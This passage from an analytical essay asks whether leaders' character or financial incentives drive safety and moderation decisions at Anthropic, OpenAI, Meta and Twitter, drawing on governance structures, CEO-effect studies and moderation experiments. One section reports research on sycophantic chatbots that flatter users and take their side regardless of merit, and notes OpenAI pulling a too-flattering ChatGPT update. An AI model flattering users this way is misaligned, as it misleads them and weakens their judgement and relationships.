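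Anthropic's share offering, which closed on November 20, 2026, gave the founders more power. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), but the buyers cannot outvote the founders, because a company owned by the seven founders holds a special share with 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. The founders use this share to elect the three directors whom the Trust does not. The share pays no dividends, and it lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the founders' company for 90 days. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree how to use the share, its votes are cast in the same proportions as the votes of the public's shares.

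Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders can now overrule the Trust if the employees, who have their own special class of shares, side with them. If he is right, the main threat to the trustees' power comes from the founders they are supposed to oversee. He expects the founders to run Anthropic for as long as enough of them stay, and the Trust to run it afterwards.

Outside investors keep some influence through contracts. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Amazon owns 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4%, in shares that have no general vote. But Anthropic's suppliers also provide finance, and their agreements determine when it can draw the money and what happens if it misses the rent. Zinner found no sign that any supplier has used these terms to pressure the company. Anthropic also kept about $117 billion from the offering and a private sale of shares,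 and owes $70.7 billion under its contracts in the year from October 2026. For now, its leaders have cash to fall back on, which OpenAI's board did not have in 2023.

### Founder control at Meta

Meta's directors have never tried to dismiss Zuckerberg. He controls a majority of the votes, and his spending suggests how much freedom this gives him. Between 2021 and 2025, Meta lost more than $70 billion on Reality Labs, which makes virtual-reality headsets and smart glasses. In October 2022, after Meta's share price collapsed, the investment firm Altimeter publicly urged the company to spend no more than $5 billion a year on this work. Zuckerberg laid off thousands of people across the company, but the division's annual losses kept growing.

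The special team working on the Chinese scam advertisements described at the start cut banned advertisements' share of Meta's revenue from China by 10 percentage points. That revenue was $18 billion a year, so the cut came to about $1.8 billion. Reality Labs lost nearly ten times as much in 2024. Meta's chief executive had defied shareholders over far larger sums, so fear of them cannot explain why the company disbanded the team. He may have seen the headsets as an investment and the lost advertising as pure cost, but then his own judgement explains why he accepted one loss and not the other.

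Courts can still restrain Zuckerberg a little. In 2017 he dropped a plan to issue non-voting shares a few days before he was due to testify in a shareholder lawsuit to stop it.

Investors often accept founder control because they expect to profit from it. Lichtenberg cites figures from Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, on technology companies that have listed since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The share structure may not be the cause, since founders of the most promising companies can demand terms that keep them in control. The returns also don't measure whether controlling founders cause more harm or less, because harm to other people hardly affects the share price.

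| Who | What they can do | What they have done |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's non-profit board | Appoint and remove the company's directors; in 2023, dismiss its chief executive directly | Dismissed Altman in 2023 and took him back five days later |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Halt the release of a model | Unknown, since its proceedings are confidential |
| Anthropic's trustees | Elect and remove four of seven directors | Elected directors; no public removal |
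| Anthropic's founders | Elect the other three directors and win most shareholder votes | Gained this power only in November 2026 |
| Meta's directors | Dismiss Zuckerberg, who could then replace them | Never dismissed him |

### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

Fried and Reiter, at Harvard Law School, think boards like OpenAI's may do not only too little, as skeptics usually expect, but also too much. They use the term "self-appointed mission guardians" for people who answer only to themselves and can override investors for the sake of a mission. Apart from OpenAI and Anthropic, they know of only one company, the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, that has combined such guardians with investors whose interests sharply conflict with the mission.

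When the consumer-goods group Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to an independent board to protect Ben & Jerry's social mission and brand. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, but Unilever appointed the chief executive and controlled operations and finance. The two sides kept their quarrels private for two decades. The directors say that in 2008 they persuaded Unilever not to close a factory in Vermont.

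In July 2021 the directors of Ben & Jerry's, which Unilever owned, decided not to renew the licence of the company that sold its ice cream in Israel, because that company also sold it in the occupied territories. Several American states sold their Unilever shares in response, and lawsuits followed. In 2022 Unilever settled with the Israeli licensee by giving him the rights to keep selling there permanently. The directors had hurt their investors and achieved the opposite of what they wanted. Unilever separated from its ice-cream business in 2025, and the new owner imposed term limits and a code of conduct that pushed the independent directors out.

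Fried and Reiter call this combination "double trouble" and the chance of it "Ben & Jerry's risk". They think double trouble happened again at OpenAI, where the directors endangered the investors' money, Altman stayed, and several of the researchers most concerned with safety eventually left to start rival companies. They argue that guardians are prone to such failures because no owner can replace them and nothing rewards them for achieving the mission. They therefore favour a "kill switch" like the one in Anthropic's original design, which let a large majority of investors dismiss the guardians. They admit that it also weakens the guardians' ability to protect the public.

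Two failures are not much to build a rule on, and both are open to other readings. Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the time of the announcement, but it published disappointing results in the same week. Murati and Sutskever might have left OpenAI anyway. (Fried also discloses that he was an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes.)

A better reply is that the guardians at both companies failed because they had too little power, not too much. Unilever could give away the Israeli business over the directors' heads, and OpenAI's staff could walk across to Microsoft. Suppose that removing a reckless chief executive would be worth 10 points to the mission, and that a failed attempt would cost it 20, because the cautious people leave and the chief executive comes back stronger. If p is the chance of success, the attempt is worthwhile only if

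10p > 20(1 − p),

so p has to be more than two thirds. If staff and investors can defeat the board half the time, sensible guardians will do nothing, which is what the usual critics predict. Overconfident ones will act and make matters worse, as Fried and Reiter fear.

Giving investors a kill switch lowers p further. It prevents some rash attempts but also discourages some that would have been right. Guardians with their own money, or with control over the computers that the staff need, would succeed more often, but they would also do more damage when they were wrong about the mission, and nobody inside the company could stop them.

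## Whether changing the leader changes the decisions

Replacing a chief executive should often change a company's decisions if character explains them, but should change little if incentives explain them and the company's revenue and rivals stay the same. Researchers have tested these predictions on thousands of companies, though rarely on decisions about safety.

### Following managers from one company to another

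Suppose a company borrows heavily for as long as one woman runs it. The cause might be her taste for debt or something about the company, and if she never works anywhere else, nobody can tell which. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, therefore followed managers who moved. They found just over 500 top managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies between 1969 and 1999. For each company and year they broke a policy, such as borrowing, into parts:

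policy = year effect + company effect + effect of current finances + manager effect + unexplained remainder.

Adding the manager effects raised the explained share of variation by a little over four percentage points on average. An increase of that size can still go with large differences between managers. The companies averaged about 0.7 acquisitions a year. A manager a quarter of the way up the ranking lowered that number by 0.49, and one three quarters of the way up raised it by 0.44.

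To check whether boards had simply hired managers to suit policies already chosen, Bertrand and Schoar pretended that each manager had joined the second company three years earlier than they did. The manager's habits from the first company almost never showed up in those three years, so the changes began after the manager arrived. But a board may choose a policy and then wait for the new manager before starting it, and Bertrand and Schoar do not claim to have measured managers' causal effect.

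Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023), in *Revisiting managerial "style"*, later repeated the analysis and got mostly weaker results. They then randomly assigned managers in the data to companies where they had never worked, and found "styles" about as strong as the real ones. Much of the apparent effect may therefore come from the statistical method. The method also cannot be applied to Zuckerberg, because he has only run one company.

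### Dividing up the variation in profit

Most researchers use a method that doesn't require managers to move between companies. They collect many years of company results and estimate how much of the variation goes with the calendar year, then how much of the rest goes with the industry, then the company, and finally the individual chief executive. That last share is called the CEO effect. A leader contributes to it if the company does consistently better or worse during her tenure than its industry and its own long-run average would suggest.

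Quigley and Hambrick (2015), in *Has the "CEO Effect" Increased in Recent Decades?*, studied 1,015 American companies and 2,732 chief executives over 60 years. The table shows how they divided the variation in profit as a percentage of sales.

| | 1950–1969 | 1970–1989 | 1990–2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 3.1% | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| Industry | 38.7% | 10.2% | 3.7% |
| Company | 41.8% | 34.6% | 33.7% |
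| Chief executive | 4.1% | 10.9% | 16.2% |
| Unexplained | 12.3% | 42.6% | 44.7% |

The chief executive's share quadrupled, while the industry's fell almost to zero. Quigley and Hambrick suggest that investors began to demand bolder strategies, competition sped up, and companies had more strategies to choose from. If so, leaders gained discretion, and the differences between them came to matter more. Even in the last period, the company's share was twice the chief executive's.

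These shares, like any CEO effect, depend on which companies are compared.

### How luck can look like leadership

Suppose a company's profit is set at random each year. It is 2 and 6 in the first leader's two years, and 7 and 9 in the second leader's. Average profit is 4 under the first and 8 under the second, so the standard calculation attributes 62% of the variation in profit to the leaders, although neither had any influence on it.

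Markus Fitza, a management researcher, raised this objection in 2014. He replaced the profit figures for a real set of companies and chief executives with random numbers. The usual method still produced a CEO effect of 13.3%, compared with 17.7% for the real profits. He concluded that only about 4 or 5 percentage points of the effect were clearly distinguishable from chance.

The size of the false effect is predictable. Each additional leader gives the calculation one more average to fit to the noise. With L leaders, F companies and N yearly results, random data will on average produce a CEO effect of

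(L − F)/(N − 1).

Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, rebuilt Fitza's test with 3,627 leaders, 1,399 companies and 20,348 yearly results. The formula gives 11.0%, exactly what they found with random numbers. They argued that researchers can correct for this chance effect either by subtracting the explanatory power that extra categories would gain by chance, or by using a *multilevel model*, which estimates how widely leaders differ after allowing for the noise in each leader's average.

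| CEO effect | Real profits | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Corrected for the number of categories | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Simple noise doesn't account for the rise in the CEO effect that Quigley and Hambrick reported. Unexplained variation did grow from 12% to 45% over their 60 years, and more noise produces a larger false effect, but their multilevel estimate also rose, from 8.6% to 26.4%.

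Fitza (2017) replied in *How much do CEOs really matter?* that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method is used. His original random numbers were independent from one year to the next, but the effects of real luck often last for years. A drug company may prosper for five years after a rival has to withdraw a product, and if a new chief executive arrived at the start, her whole tenure will look distinctive. Correcting for the number of leaders doesn't remove this kind of luck. It remains unclear whether leaders explain a fifth of the variation in profit or almost none of it.

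### Deaths, illness and retirement

Deaths and illnesses come closer to an experiment than most changes of leader, because no board chooses when they happen.

Quigley, Crossland and Campbell (2017), in *Shareholder Perceptions of the Changing Impact of CEOs*, studied 240 chief executives of American public companies who died suddenly in office. They measured how far each company's share price moved, up or down, beyond what the overall market's movement would have predicted. The average movement over the day of the death and the next three trading days was 3.0% in 1950–1969 and 7.9% in 1990–2009. Prices rose after 100 of the deaths, which suggests that investors expected the successor to do better. Investors evidently don't regard chief executives as interchangeable, but they may be wrong. They were also judging the company's value rather than how it treated the public.

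Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon studied 12,753 Danish firms in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020). They found that a ten-day hospital stay by the chief executive cut operating profitability by 0.5 percentage points, or 5.8% of its average. The result held for illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, so the companies' poor performance probably didn't cause the illnesses. When other senior managers went to hospital, the effect was about half as large. In an earlier working paper, Bennedsen and colleagues found that profits also tended to fall after a death in the chief executive's immediate family.

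This is good evidence that a chief executive's work has value. It is much weaker evidence about character, because it compares the same leader at work and absent. The absence of either of two chief executives could hurt a company equally, even if both would make the same decisions about safety.

Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), in *Managers with and without Style*, looked at what American companies did after a chief executive left because of death, ill health or ordinary retirement. Company policies changed no more than usual. After other departures, which boards are more likely to have brought about, the changes were unusually large, especially if the board had many candidates to choose from. Fee and colleagues infer that leaders do have styles, but that boards anticipate those styles and choose leaders accordingly. On this evidence, replacing a leader changes a company mainly when the board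 wants it to change.

### Social responsibility and misconduct

Profit is a poor proxy for safety decisions. *How much influence do CEOs have on company actions and outcomes?* (Wernicke, Sajko and Boone, 2022) instead uses ratings of corporate social responsibility, which cover how companies treat employees, customers, communities and the environment. Its main source was KLD, a firm that records whether a company has particular "strengths" and "concerns" (potential problems, such as a poor environmental record). The sample contained 1,199 chief executives at 819 American companies between 1993 and 2015.

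Chief executives accounted for about 30% of the variation in the overall ratings, but 21% for concerns alone, which are closer to harm. Industry mattered more for concerns than for the overall ratings. Leaders seem to influence a company's good works more than the damage it does.

The estimate depends heavily on the method. With the older methods, the same ratings gave CEO effects of 7% to 22%. Suppose a company scores 5 under its first leader, 10 under its second and 12 under its third. The older methods measure the second leader's effect against the company's average of 9, which gives 1 point. Wernicke and colleagues measure it against her predecessor's score, which gives 5. Their comparison is closer to what a board wants to know when it considers replacing someone. But it also counts as her effect anything else that changed at the company after she arrived, such as a merger or a new law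 that affected her company more than its competitors.

For the 359 successions that followed a death, illness or ordinary retirement, they still found a CEO effect of 27%. This seems to contradict Fee and colleagues, whose classification of departures they used. Perhaps leaders have more freedom over social responsibility, which the law mostly leaves voluntary, than over investment and borrowing. But unlike Fee and colleagues, Wernicke and colleagues did not test whether policies changed more than usual after a departure. Ratings can drift for years under any leader, so some of the 27% may be ordinary drift.

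One result supports the theory that leaders matter more when they have more discretion. The CEO effect was 33% in industries that give executives a lot of freedom and 27% in those that give them little. The gap was about the same between companies whose new leaders inherited plenty of spare resources and those whose leaders inherited few.

Researchers who study misconduct can measure a leader's traits separately from the decisions those traits are supposed to explain. Robert Davidson, Aiyesha Dey and Abbie Smith reported in 2015 that executives with a record of offences outside work, including traffic offences, were more likely to have committed accounting fraud. But this could also be because careless boards both hire such people and fail to supervise them.

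Ratings and fraud cases are only indirect evidence about how AI and platform companies make safety decisions. Fraud is illegal and usually deceives investors, while releasing a model after two weeks of testing instead of eight may break no law. A social responsibility rating can rise because a company gives more to charity, and it doesn't fall for problems that outsiders never hear about. The 21% for concerns is the closest available figure, but it covers problems that a ratings firm could see at ordinary American companies.

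### Twitter before and after Musk

Twitter is a more direct test because its leader changed abruptly while its business model stayed the same. It earned about 90% of its revenue from advertising when Musk bought it for $44 billion on October 27, 2022. He dismissed the chief executive that day and did the job himself until June 2023.

Musk laid off about half of the roughly 7,500 employees within days, and by his own account only about 1,500 were left the following April. The number of engineers working on trust and safety fell from 279 to 55, according to figures Australia's online safety regulator later obtained from the company. Musk also restored many banned accounts, including Donald Trump's, and stopped enforcing the rule against false claims about Covid-19. In April 2023 the company dropped an explicit ban on deliberately misgendering transgender people.

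In a 2025 study in *PLOS One*, Daniel Hickey and colleagues measured hate speech on Twitter before and after Musk bought it. They searched posts from January 2022 to June 2023 for slurs and used software to discard those that were not hateful. The weekly rate of hateful posts was about 50% higher after the purchase than in the months before it, and it stayed high until at least May 2023. Racist, homophobic and transphobic posts all increased. Likes on hateful posts also rose, which suggests that more people were seeing them. Musk had said in November 2022 that views of hate speech were down by a third, but outsiders could not check the company's figures.

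Hickey and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any particular policy, and it began just before Musk took over. Some users may have posted more slurs because they expected him to tolerate them, whatever his staff did. The count therefore measures what users posted under a new owner, while the restored accounts and abandoned rules are direct evidence of the company's decisions.

Advertisers reacted much as the advertising view predicts. In July 2023 Musk said that advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Revenue from advertising had been about $4.5 billion in 2021, so the loss was roughly $2 billion a year. In November 2023 several large companies suspended their advertising after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post. He told them from a conference stage, with an obscenity, not to come back.

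A leader who only wanted advertising revenue would have brought back the old rules. Musk may not have foreseen the loss, since he began by assuring advertisers that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape", but he knew about it by the summer of 2023 and still did not restore the rules. That is strong evidence that a leader with full control can put his own convictions ahead of the company's main source of income. It also shows that advertisers had been restraining the platform, and that they cannot do so when an owner can afford to ignore them.

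Looser moderation was only one cause of the $2 billion loss. Advertisers were also reacting to Musk's own posts and to a botched launch of paid verification badges, which let pranksters impersonate companies. Besides advertising revenue, owning the platform gave Musk political influence, and its posts became training data for his AI company, xAI. Incentives could therefore explain his decisions as giving up one reward for others. But he founded xAI only in 2023, after most of these decisions, and few other owners would have valued the political influence as he did.

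Twitter's ownership and finances changed along with its leader. It went from publicly traded to privately held, so no outside shareholder could force Musk to protect its revenue. It also took on about $13 billion of debt to fund the purchase. Interest came to more than $1 billion a year, and the company had lost $221 million in 2021. Any buyer who borrowed that much would have had to cut costs, so the layoffs reveal little about Musk. With so few staff left, moderation might have suffered even under an owner who wanted to keep it. Restoring banned accounts, however, saved almost no money and put revenue at risk. Musk's stated views on free speech, rather than the debt, explain that decision.

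Twitter's board accepted Musk's price and sued him when he tried to withdraw, but it had not chosen him in order to loosen the rules. The new direction came from Musk as the buyer, whereas in some successions a board decides on a new direction and hires someone to carry it out.

The company later changed its chief executive without changing its owner. In June 2023 Linda Yaccarino, who had run advertising sales at the broadcaster NBCUniversal, took over from Musk. Her background suited her to restoring the rules that advertisers preferred, and she spent much of her time trying to win advertisers back. But Musk kept control of the company and its technology, and the old rules did not return. She left in 2025. Her appointment changed Twitter's decisions far less than Musk's takeover had.

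### Why the evidence stops short of frontier AI

Frontier AI companies have changed leaders too rarely for any of these methods to work. Amodei has run Anthropic since its founding, Hassabis has led Google's AI division or its predecessor since 2010, and Zuckerberg has always run Meta. If every company has had only one leader, L equals F in the formula above, and the data cannot separate the leader's effect from the company's, no matter how many years of results they cover.

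Some senior people have moved between companies, like the managers Bertrand and Schoar studied, but Amodei, Sutskever and Murati went to companies they had founded, where they helped to choose the investors, products and rules. Anthropic has had no earlier leader to compare with Amodei, and where the company has been cautious, the staff who followed him there may be as responsible as he is.

Researchers also lack a comparable outcome to measure. No ratings firm has twenty years of records on how long each AI company tested its models or how often it held one back. The harms that worry people most have not happened, so no measure of past results can include them. Studies of ordinary companies make it reasonable to expect that leaders have some influence, and Twitter shows that a controlling owner can have a great deal, but neither provides a figure that applies to OpenAI or Anthropic.

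OpenAI nearly provided a test in November 2023, when Emmett Shear became its second interim chief executive. Two months earlier, he had said publicly that he favoured slowing AI development down sharply. The company had the same revenue, investors and technology as under Altman, but Shear held the job for only about three days.

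## Whether changing the incentives changes the decisions

If incentives explain how companies handle harm, a company should decide differently when its rewards change, even if the same person stays in charge. The advertising view also depends on the more basic claim that removing harmful content costs a platform money.

### What hiding toxic posts did to revenue

In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested that claim without the platforms' help. They recruited 742 people, mostly through advertisements on Twitter, to install a browser extension that recorded what they saw on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. After two weeks, the extension began hiding toxic posts and comments from a randomly chosen group, without telling them. It hid any text that software estimated more than 30% of readers would call toxic, meaning rude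 or disrespectful enough to drive people out of a discussion. Over six weeks, it hid about 7% of the posts and comments that would have appeared on their screens.

As a result, the group spent 9.2% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there and 6% fewer on Twitter. The estimated lost revenue was $440 across all the participants, or about 60 cents each. In a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, those who saw more toxic posts were 18% more likely to open the comments. Doing so earned them nothing, so toxic posts seem to make people curious.

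If users see 27% fewer advertisements, the price of each must rise by 1/0.73 − 1, or 37%, to make up for the lost views, according to the formula in the section on advertising. If they see 6% fewer, the price must rise by 6.4%. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues doubt that advertisers would pay enough extra. The average price of a thousand advertising views on Twitter fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, after Musk loosened moderation, but rose to $2.23 in 2024.

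Like the companies' own tests, the experiment could not detect new users a calmer platform might attract. The participants also spent 22% more time on other sites, mainly other social media such as Reddit. If every platform had also hidden toxic posts, people would have had fewer places to go, and each company would probably have lost less. Competition therefore causes part of the loss from moderation, and a rule that bound all platforms would reduce that loss.

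An experiment on an Indian app resembling TikTok supports the same conclusion. The app showed some users randomly chosen posts instead of personalized ones, and they shared fewer toxic posts. According to *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), this was mostly because they viewed fewer posts overall. To get the same reduction in toxic sharing, the company would have had to accept most of the drop in use.

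Harm and revenue seem to move together, at least for toxic posts, but it is less clear who suffers the harm. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a later experiment with 664 people, in which hiding toxic posts made the people who would have read them more anxious and depressed. The share with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding random posts had no such effect. Those who no longer saw the toxic posts also became lonelier, perhaps because many hostile posts came from people they knew or from their own political side. The researchers still regard toxic content as harmful, because other studies link online hate speech to violence against minorities. Those victims may never use the platform, so the harm would not show up in its revenue or its users' wellbeing.

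These experiments measure a temptation that any leader of an advertising company would face. None of them shows that an executive kept toxic posts to earn more. Someone who explains decisions by character can accept every figure and still argue that Zuckerberg could afford to give up the extra revenue.

### Engagement and what users say they want

Platforms often defend how they rank posts by saying they give people what they want. In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues tested this claim with 806 Twitter users for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking put first and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

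The tweets chosen for engagement expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility towards political opponents, by 0.24. Users liked these tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06, but liked the political ones less, by 0.18. Twitter's own tests had found that this ranking kept people on the platform longer, so a company that pursues time spent will show people political tweets they would rather not see.

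Milli and colleagues also simulated a ranking based on what users said they wanted. It contained less anger and less political hostility, though the hostility fell mainly because the ranking dropped tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards users' political opponents stayed about the same. A leader who wanted a better ranking than one based on engagement would still have to decide what "better" meant, and users' stated wishes would not settle it.

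Musk owned Twitter at the time, but the company had ranked tweets by predicted engagement before he arrived, and TikTok reportedly did something similar. His character cannot explain why Twitter adopted the practice or why rivals shared it, though it might explain why he kept it.

### Whether people return to chatbots that flatter them

Many critics expect AI companies to be similarly tempted to build chatbots that flatter users. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with or praise users whether or not they deserve it. Three recent sets of experiments tested whether people prefer sycophantic chatbots.

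In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with an AI model that either took their side or disapproved of what they had done. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people tried three unlabelled chatbots and chose one to continue with. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 people made decisions such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Some first consulted an ordinary chatbot, and others consulted one instructed to be more flattering.

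| Experiment | What the flattering AI competed with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | A model that disapproved of the user's conduct | People said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering one |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral chatbot and a challenging one | 54.6% chose the flattering one |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot, already somewhat flattering | People were 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose the more flattering one again |

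The results look contradictory because they come from different comparisons. People prefer a chatbot that takes their side to one that criticizes them, especially after a quarrel, but they don't seem to want more flattery than ordinary chatbots provide. The topic may matter too, since people want to get an investment right but may want comfort when they describe a fight with a sister.

The harm also varies. People in the live conversations about quarrels became 10% less willing to make amends if the model had taken their side. In a three-week study of 1,364 people by Ibrahim and colleagues, those who talked to a flattering chatbot were slightly less satisfied afterwards with their dealings with other people than those who talked to a neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot, though it flattered, drew people away from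 their first inclination, and those who had leaned in opposite directions ended up closer together.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that companies have little incentive to reduce flattery because it drives engagement. Their own evidence is what people said they would do after one conversation, and nobody in these experiments was deciding whether to renew a subscription. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models. All gave users more arguments for their first inclination than against it, but the newer models were no more flattering than those from 2024. If companies profit from flattery, they appear to have stopped increasing it at roughly the level users like.

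A leader's judgement could produce the same pattern. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it made the chatbot too flattering. Managers would have done this whether they cared about users or only feared ridicule.

### The advertiser boycotts of 2017 and 2020

Advertisers can quickly change a platform's incentives by withdrawing their money. In early 2017 The Times of London reported that ads for well-known brands were running alongside extremist videos on YouTube, so some of the money went to the people who had posted the videos. The British government suspended its advertising, as did companies including AT&T, Verizon and Johnson & Johnson. They wanted to keep their brands away from such videos and have more say over where their ads appeared. The investment bank Nomura estimated that the boycott could cost YouTube $750 million, about 9% of the $8.15 billion that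 Alphabet later reported as YouTube's advertising revenue for the year.

Google apologized within days. It gave advertisers more control, and YouTube stopped running ads on channels with fewer than 10,000 views in total. In 2018 it raised the minimum to 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year. These rules met the advertisers' demand by separating their brands from obscure videos, but most of the videos stayed up. YouTube went further in June 2017, when it stopped recommending some inflammatory videos that did not quite break its rules. By then terrorists had attacked Manchester and London, and governments were also pressing the company.

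Susan Wojcicki ran YouTube before, during and after the boycott, so a change of leader cannot explain the new rules. The newspaper reports brought information and financial pressure at the same time, so a defender of the character view could argue that she acted because she learned something new. But the money seems to have mattered more, because governments had complained about extremist videos for years and the first measures protected advertisers more than viewers.

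A group of American civil rights organizations called Stop Hate for Profit urged companies to stop advertising on Facebook throughout July 2020, after Facebook left up a post by President Trump that said "when the looting starts, the shooting starts". More than 1,000 companies joined the boycott. Its ten demands included a senior executive with civil rights expertise, regular independent audits, refunds for advertisements shown beside content that Facebook later removed, and the removal of groups devoted to white supremacy or Holocaust denial.

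Yet little revenue was at stake. The research firm Pathmatics estimated that Facebook's 100 biggest advertisers spent $4.2 billion in 2019, about 6% of its advertising revenue. If all of them had left for a month, Facebook would have lost around $350 million, or half a percent of a year's revenue. Most of its more than eight million advertisers were small businesses that had few other ways to reach customers. Facebook's shares fell 8% on the day Unilever joined but soon recovered, and revenue in the following quarter was 22% higher than a year earlier.

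Facebook made some concessions but did not accept the demands as a whole. It began labelling posts that broke its rules but stayed up because they were newsworthy, agreed to an outside audit of its controls for advertisers and created a senior civil rights post. According to a transcript that The Information published at the time, Zuckerberg told employees that he would not change policy in response to a threat to a small share of revenue, "or to any percent of our revenue".

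That remark supports the character explanation, since it describes a leader who would resist advertisers however much revenue he lost. But a loss of half a percent of revenue was too small to test that. A leader who cared only about profit might also have refused, to discourage future boycotts. Musk's refusal to restore Twitter's rules after it lost about half its advertising revenue is much stronger evidence of conviction. Facebook did ban Holocaust denial three months after the boycott, when Zuckerberg said that data on rising antisemitic violence had changed his mind. If he was sincere, his change of mind led to a ban that the boycott had not brought about.

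### Meta ends fact-checking in the United States

On January 7, 2025, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would stop paying independent organizations in the United States to check the accuracy of posts on Facebook, Instagram and Threads. Users would write corrections instead, as they do on X. Meta also dropped some restrictions on what people could say about immigration and gender. It would use software to look for the most serious violations, such as terrorism and child exploitation, and leave lesser ones until somebody reported them. Zuckerberg accepted that Meta would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also remove fewer innocent people's posts by mistake.

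The political situation had changed, while Meta's leader and business model had not. Trump, who had threatened Zuckerberg with prison the year before, was due to take office 13 days later, and the government was about to take Meta to trial to try to make it sell Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta had given $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, and Zuckerberg said he wanted to work with the new president against foreign governments that regulate American platforms. When a reporter asked Trump whether his threats had led to Meta's change, he answered, "Probably." The money saved on fact-checking was too small to explain the change, since Meta had put the cost of that work at about $100 million over several years and its revenue in 2024 was $164.5 billion.

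Zuckerberg gave a different explanation, saying that fact-checkers had been politically biased and that the election felt like a cultural turning point towards free speech. He had defended similar views in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019, and in August 2024 he told Congress that he regretted giving in to the Biden administration's pressure over posts about Covid-19. On this account, he had long wanted looser rules, and the election freed him to introduce them.

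The dates support the incentives explanation. Zuckerberg started the fact-checking programme in December 2016, when critics were blaming Facebook for spreading false stories during the election, and ended it when the critics with power were on the other side. An unchanging belief cannot by itself explain both decisions. But it may explain how far he went, since Meta could have ended fact-checking without also relaxing its rules on insults about gender.

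Meta's finance chief told investors a few weeks after the change that it had not noticeably affected advertisers' spending, and the company's revenue rose 22% in 2025. Meta's own figures for the first quarter of 2025 showed a modest increase in harm. Bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% of content views on Facebook to 0.07–0.08%, while mistaken removals in the United States fell by about half. But the harm figures count only content that breaks the rules, so they leave out posts that the new rules allow.

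### OpenAI starts selling advertisements

At OpenAI the pressure was financial. In 2024 Altman called ads a last resort and said he hated them as "an aesthetic choice" (quoted by the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights). When the company announced its first ad tests in January 2026, it faced the projected $14 billion loss described earlier. Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Test Targeted Ads in ChatGPT, Stepping Up Revenue Push* (2026) linked the decision to a broader search for revenue before a possible share offering.

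The tests covered American users of ChatGPT's free version and its $8-a-month subscription. OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed them, though it gave no figures. By August the ads had reached Britain, Japan, Brazil and several other countries. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* says that by October the service covered 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had used it. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reports that there were 20,000 advertisers in late August and describes the expansion as a way to help cover the cost of AI.

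Revenue grew just as quickly. According to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), OpenAI's finance chief said that advertising was bringing in money at a rate of $2 billion a year before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, a busy day for online shopping. The higher rate may not last. Even if it did, it would cover less than a tenth of what OpenAI spent in 2025, so the company still has a strong reason to sell more.

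Advertisers may also push OpenAI for better results. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) reports that advertising agencies complained in August that their ChatGPT campaigns were not performing. OpenAI could improve results by using more of what it knows about each user or by making ads more prominent. Its principles limit both, so outsiders can watch whether it keeps to those limits.

This sequence fits the incentive explanation well. But people who distrust Altman can reply that his dislike of advertising was never a commitment. He had called advertising a last resort, which didn't rule it out, and former colleagues complain that he tells people what they want to hear.

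The character explanation is stronger when applied to the causes of OpenAI's losses. Altman chose to offer ChatGPT free to hundreds of millions of people and to spend far more on computing than the company earned. Almost any chief executive facing a $14 billion loss would have considered advertisements, but a more cautious one might have avoided so large a loss. Incentives therefore explain the January 2026 decision better than they explain why OpenAI needed the money.

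### Earnings targets and stock options in other industries

Other industries offer larger samples. Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel studied workplace injuries at American companies in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (2017). Financial analysts forecast a company's profits before it publishes them, and its share price often falls if it misses the forecast by even a cent per share. A manager who expects to fall slightly short can make up the difference by postponing maintenance, cutting training or making people work faster.

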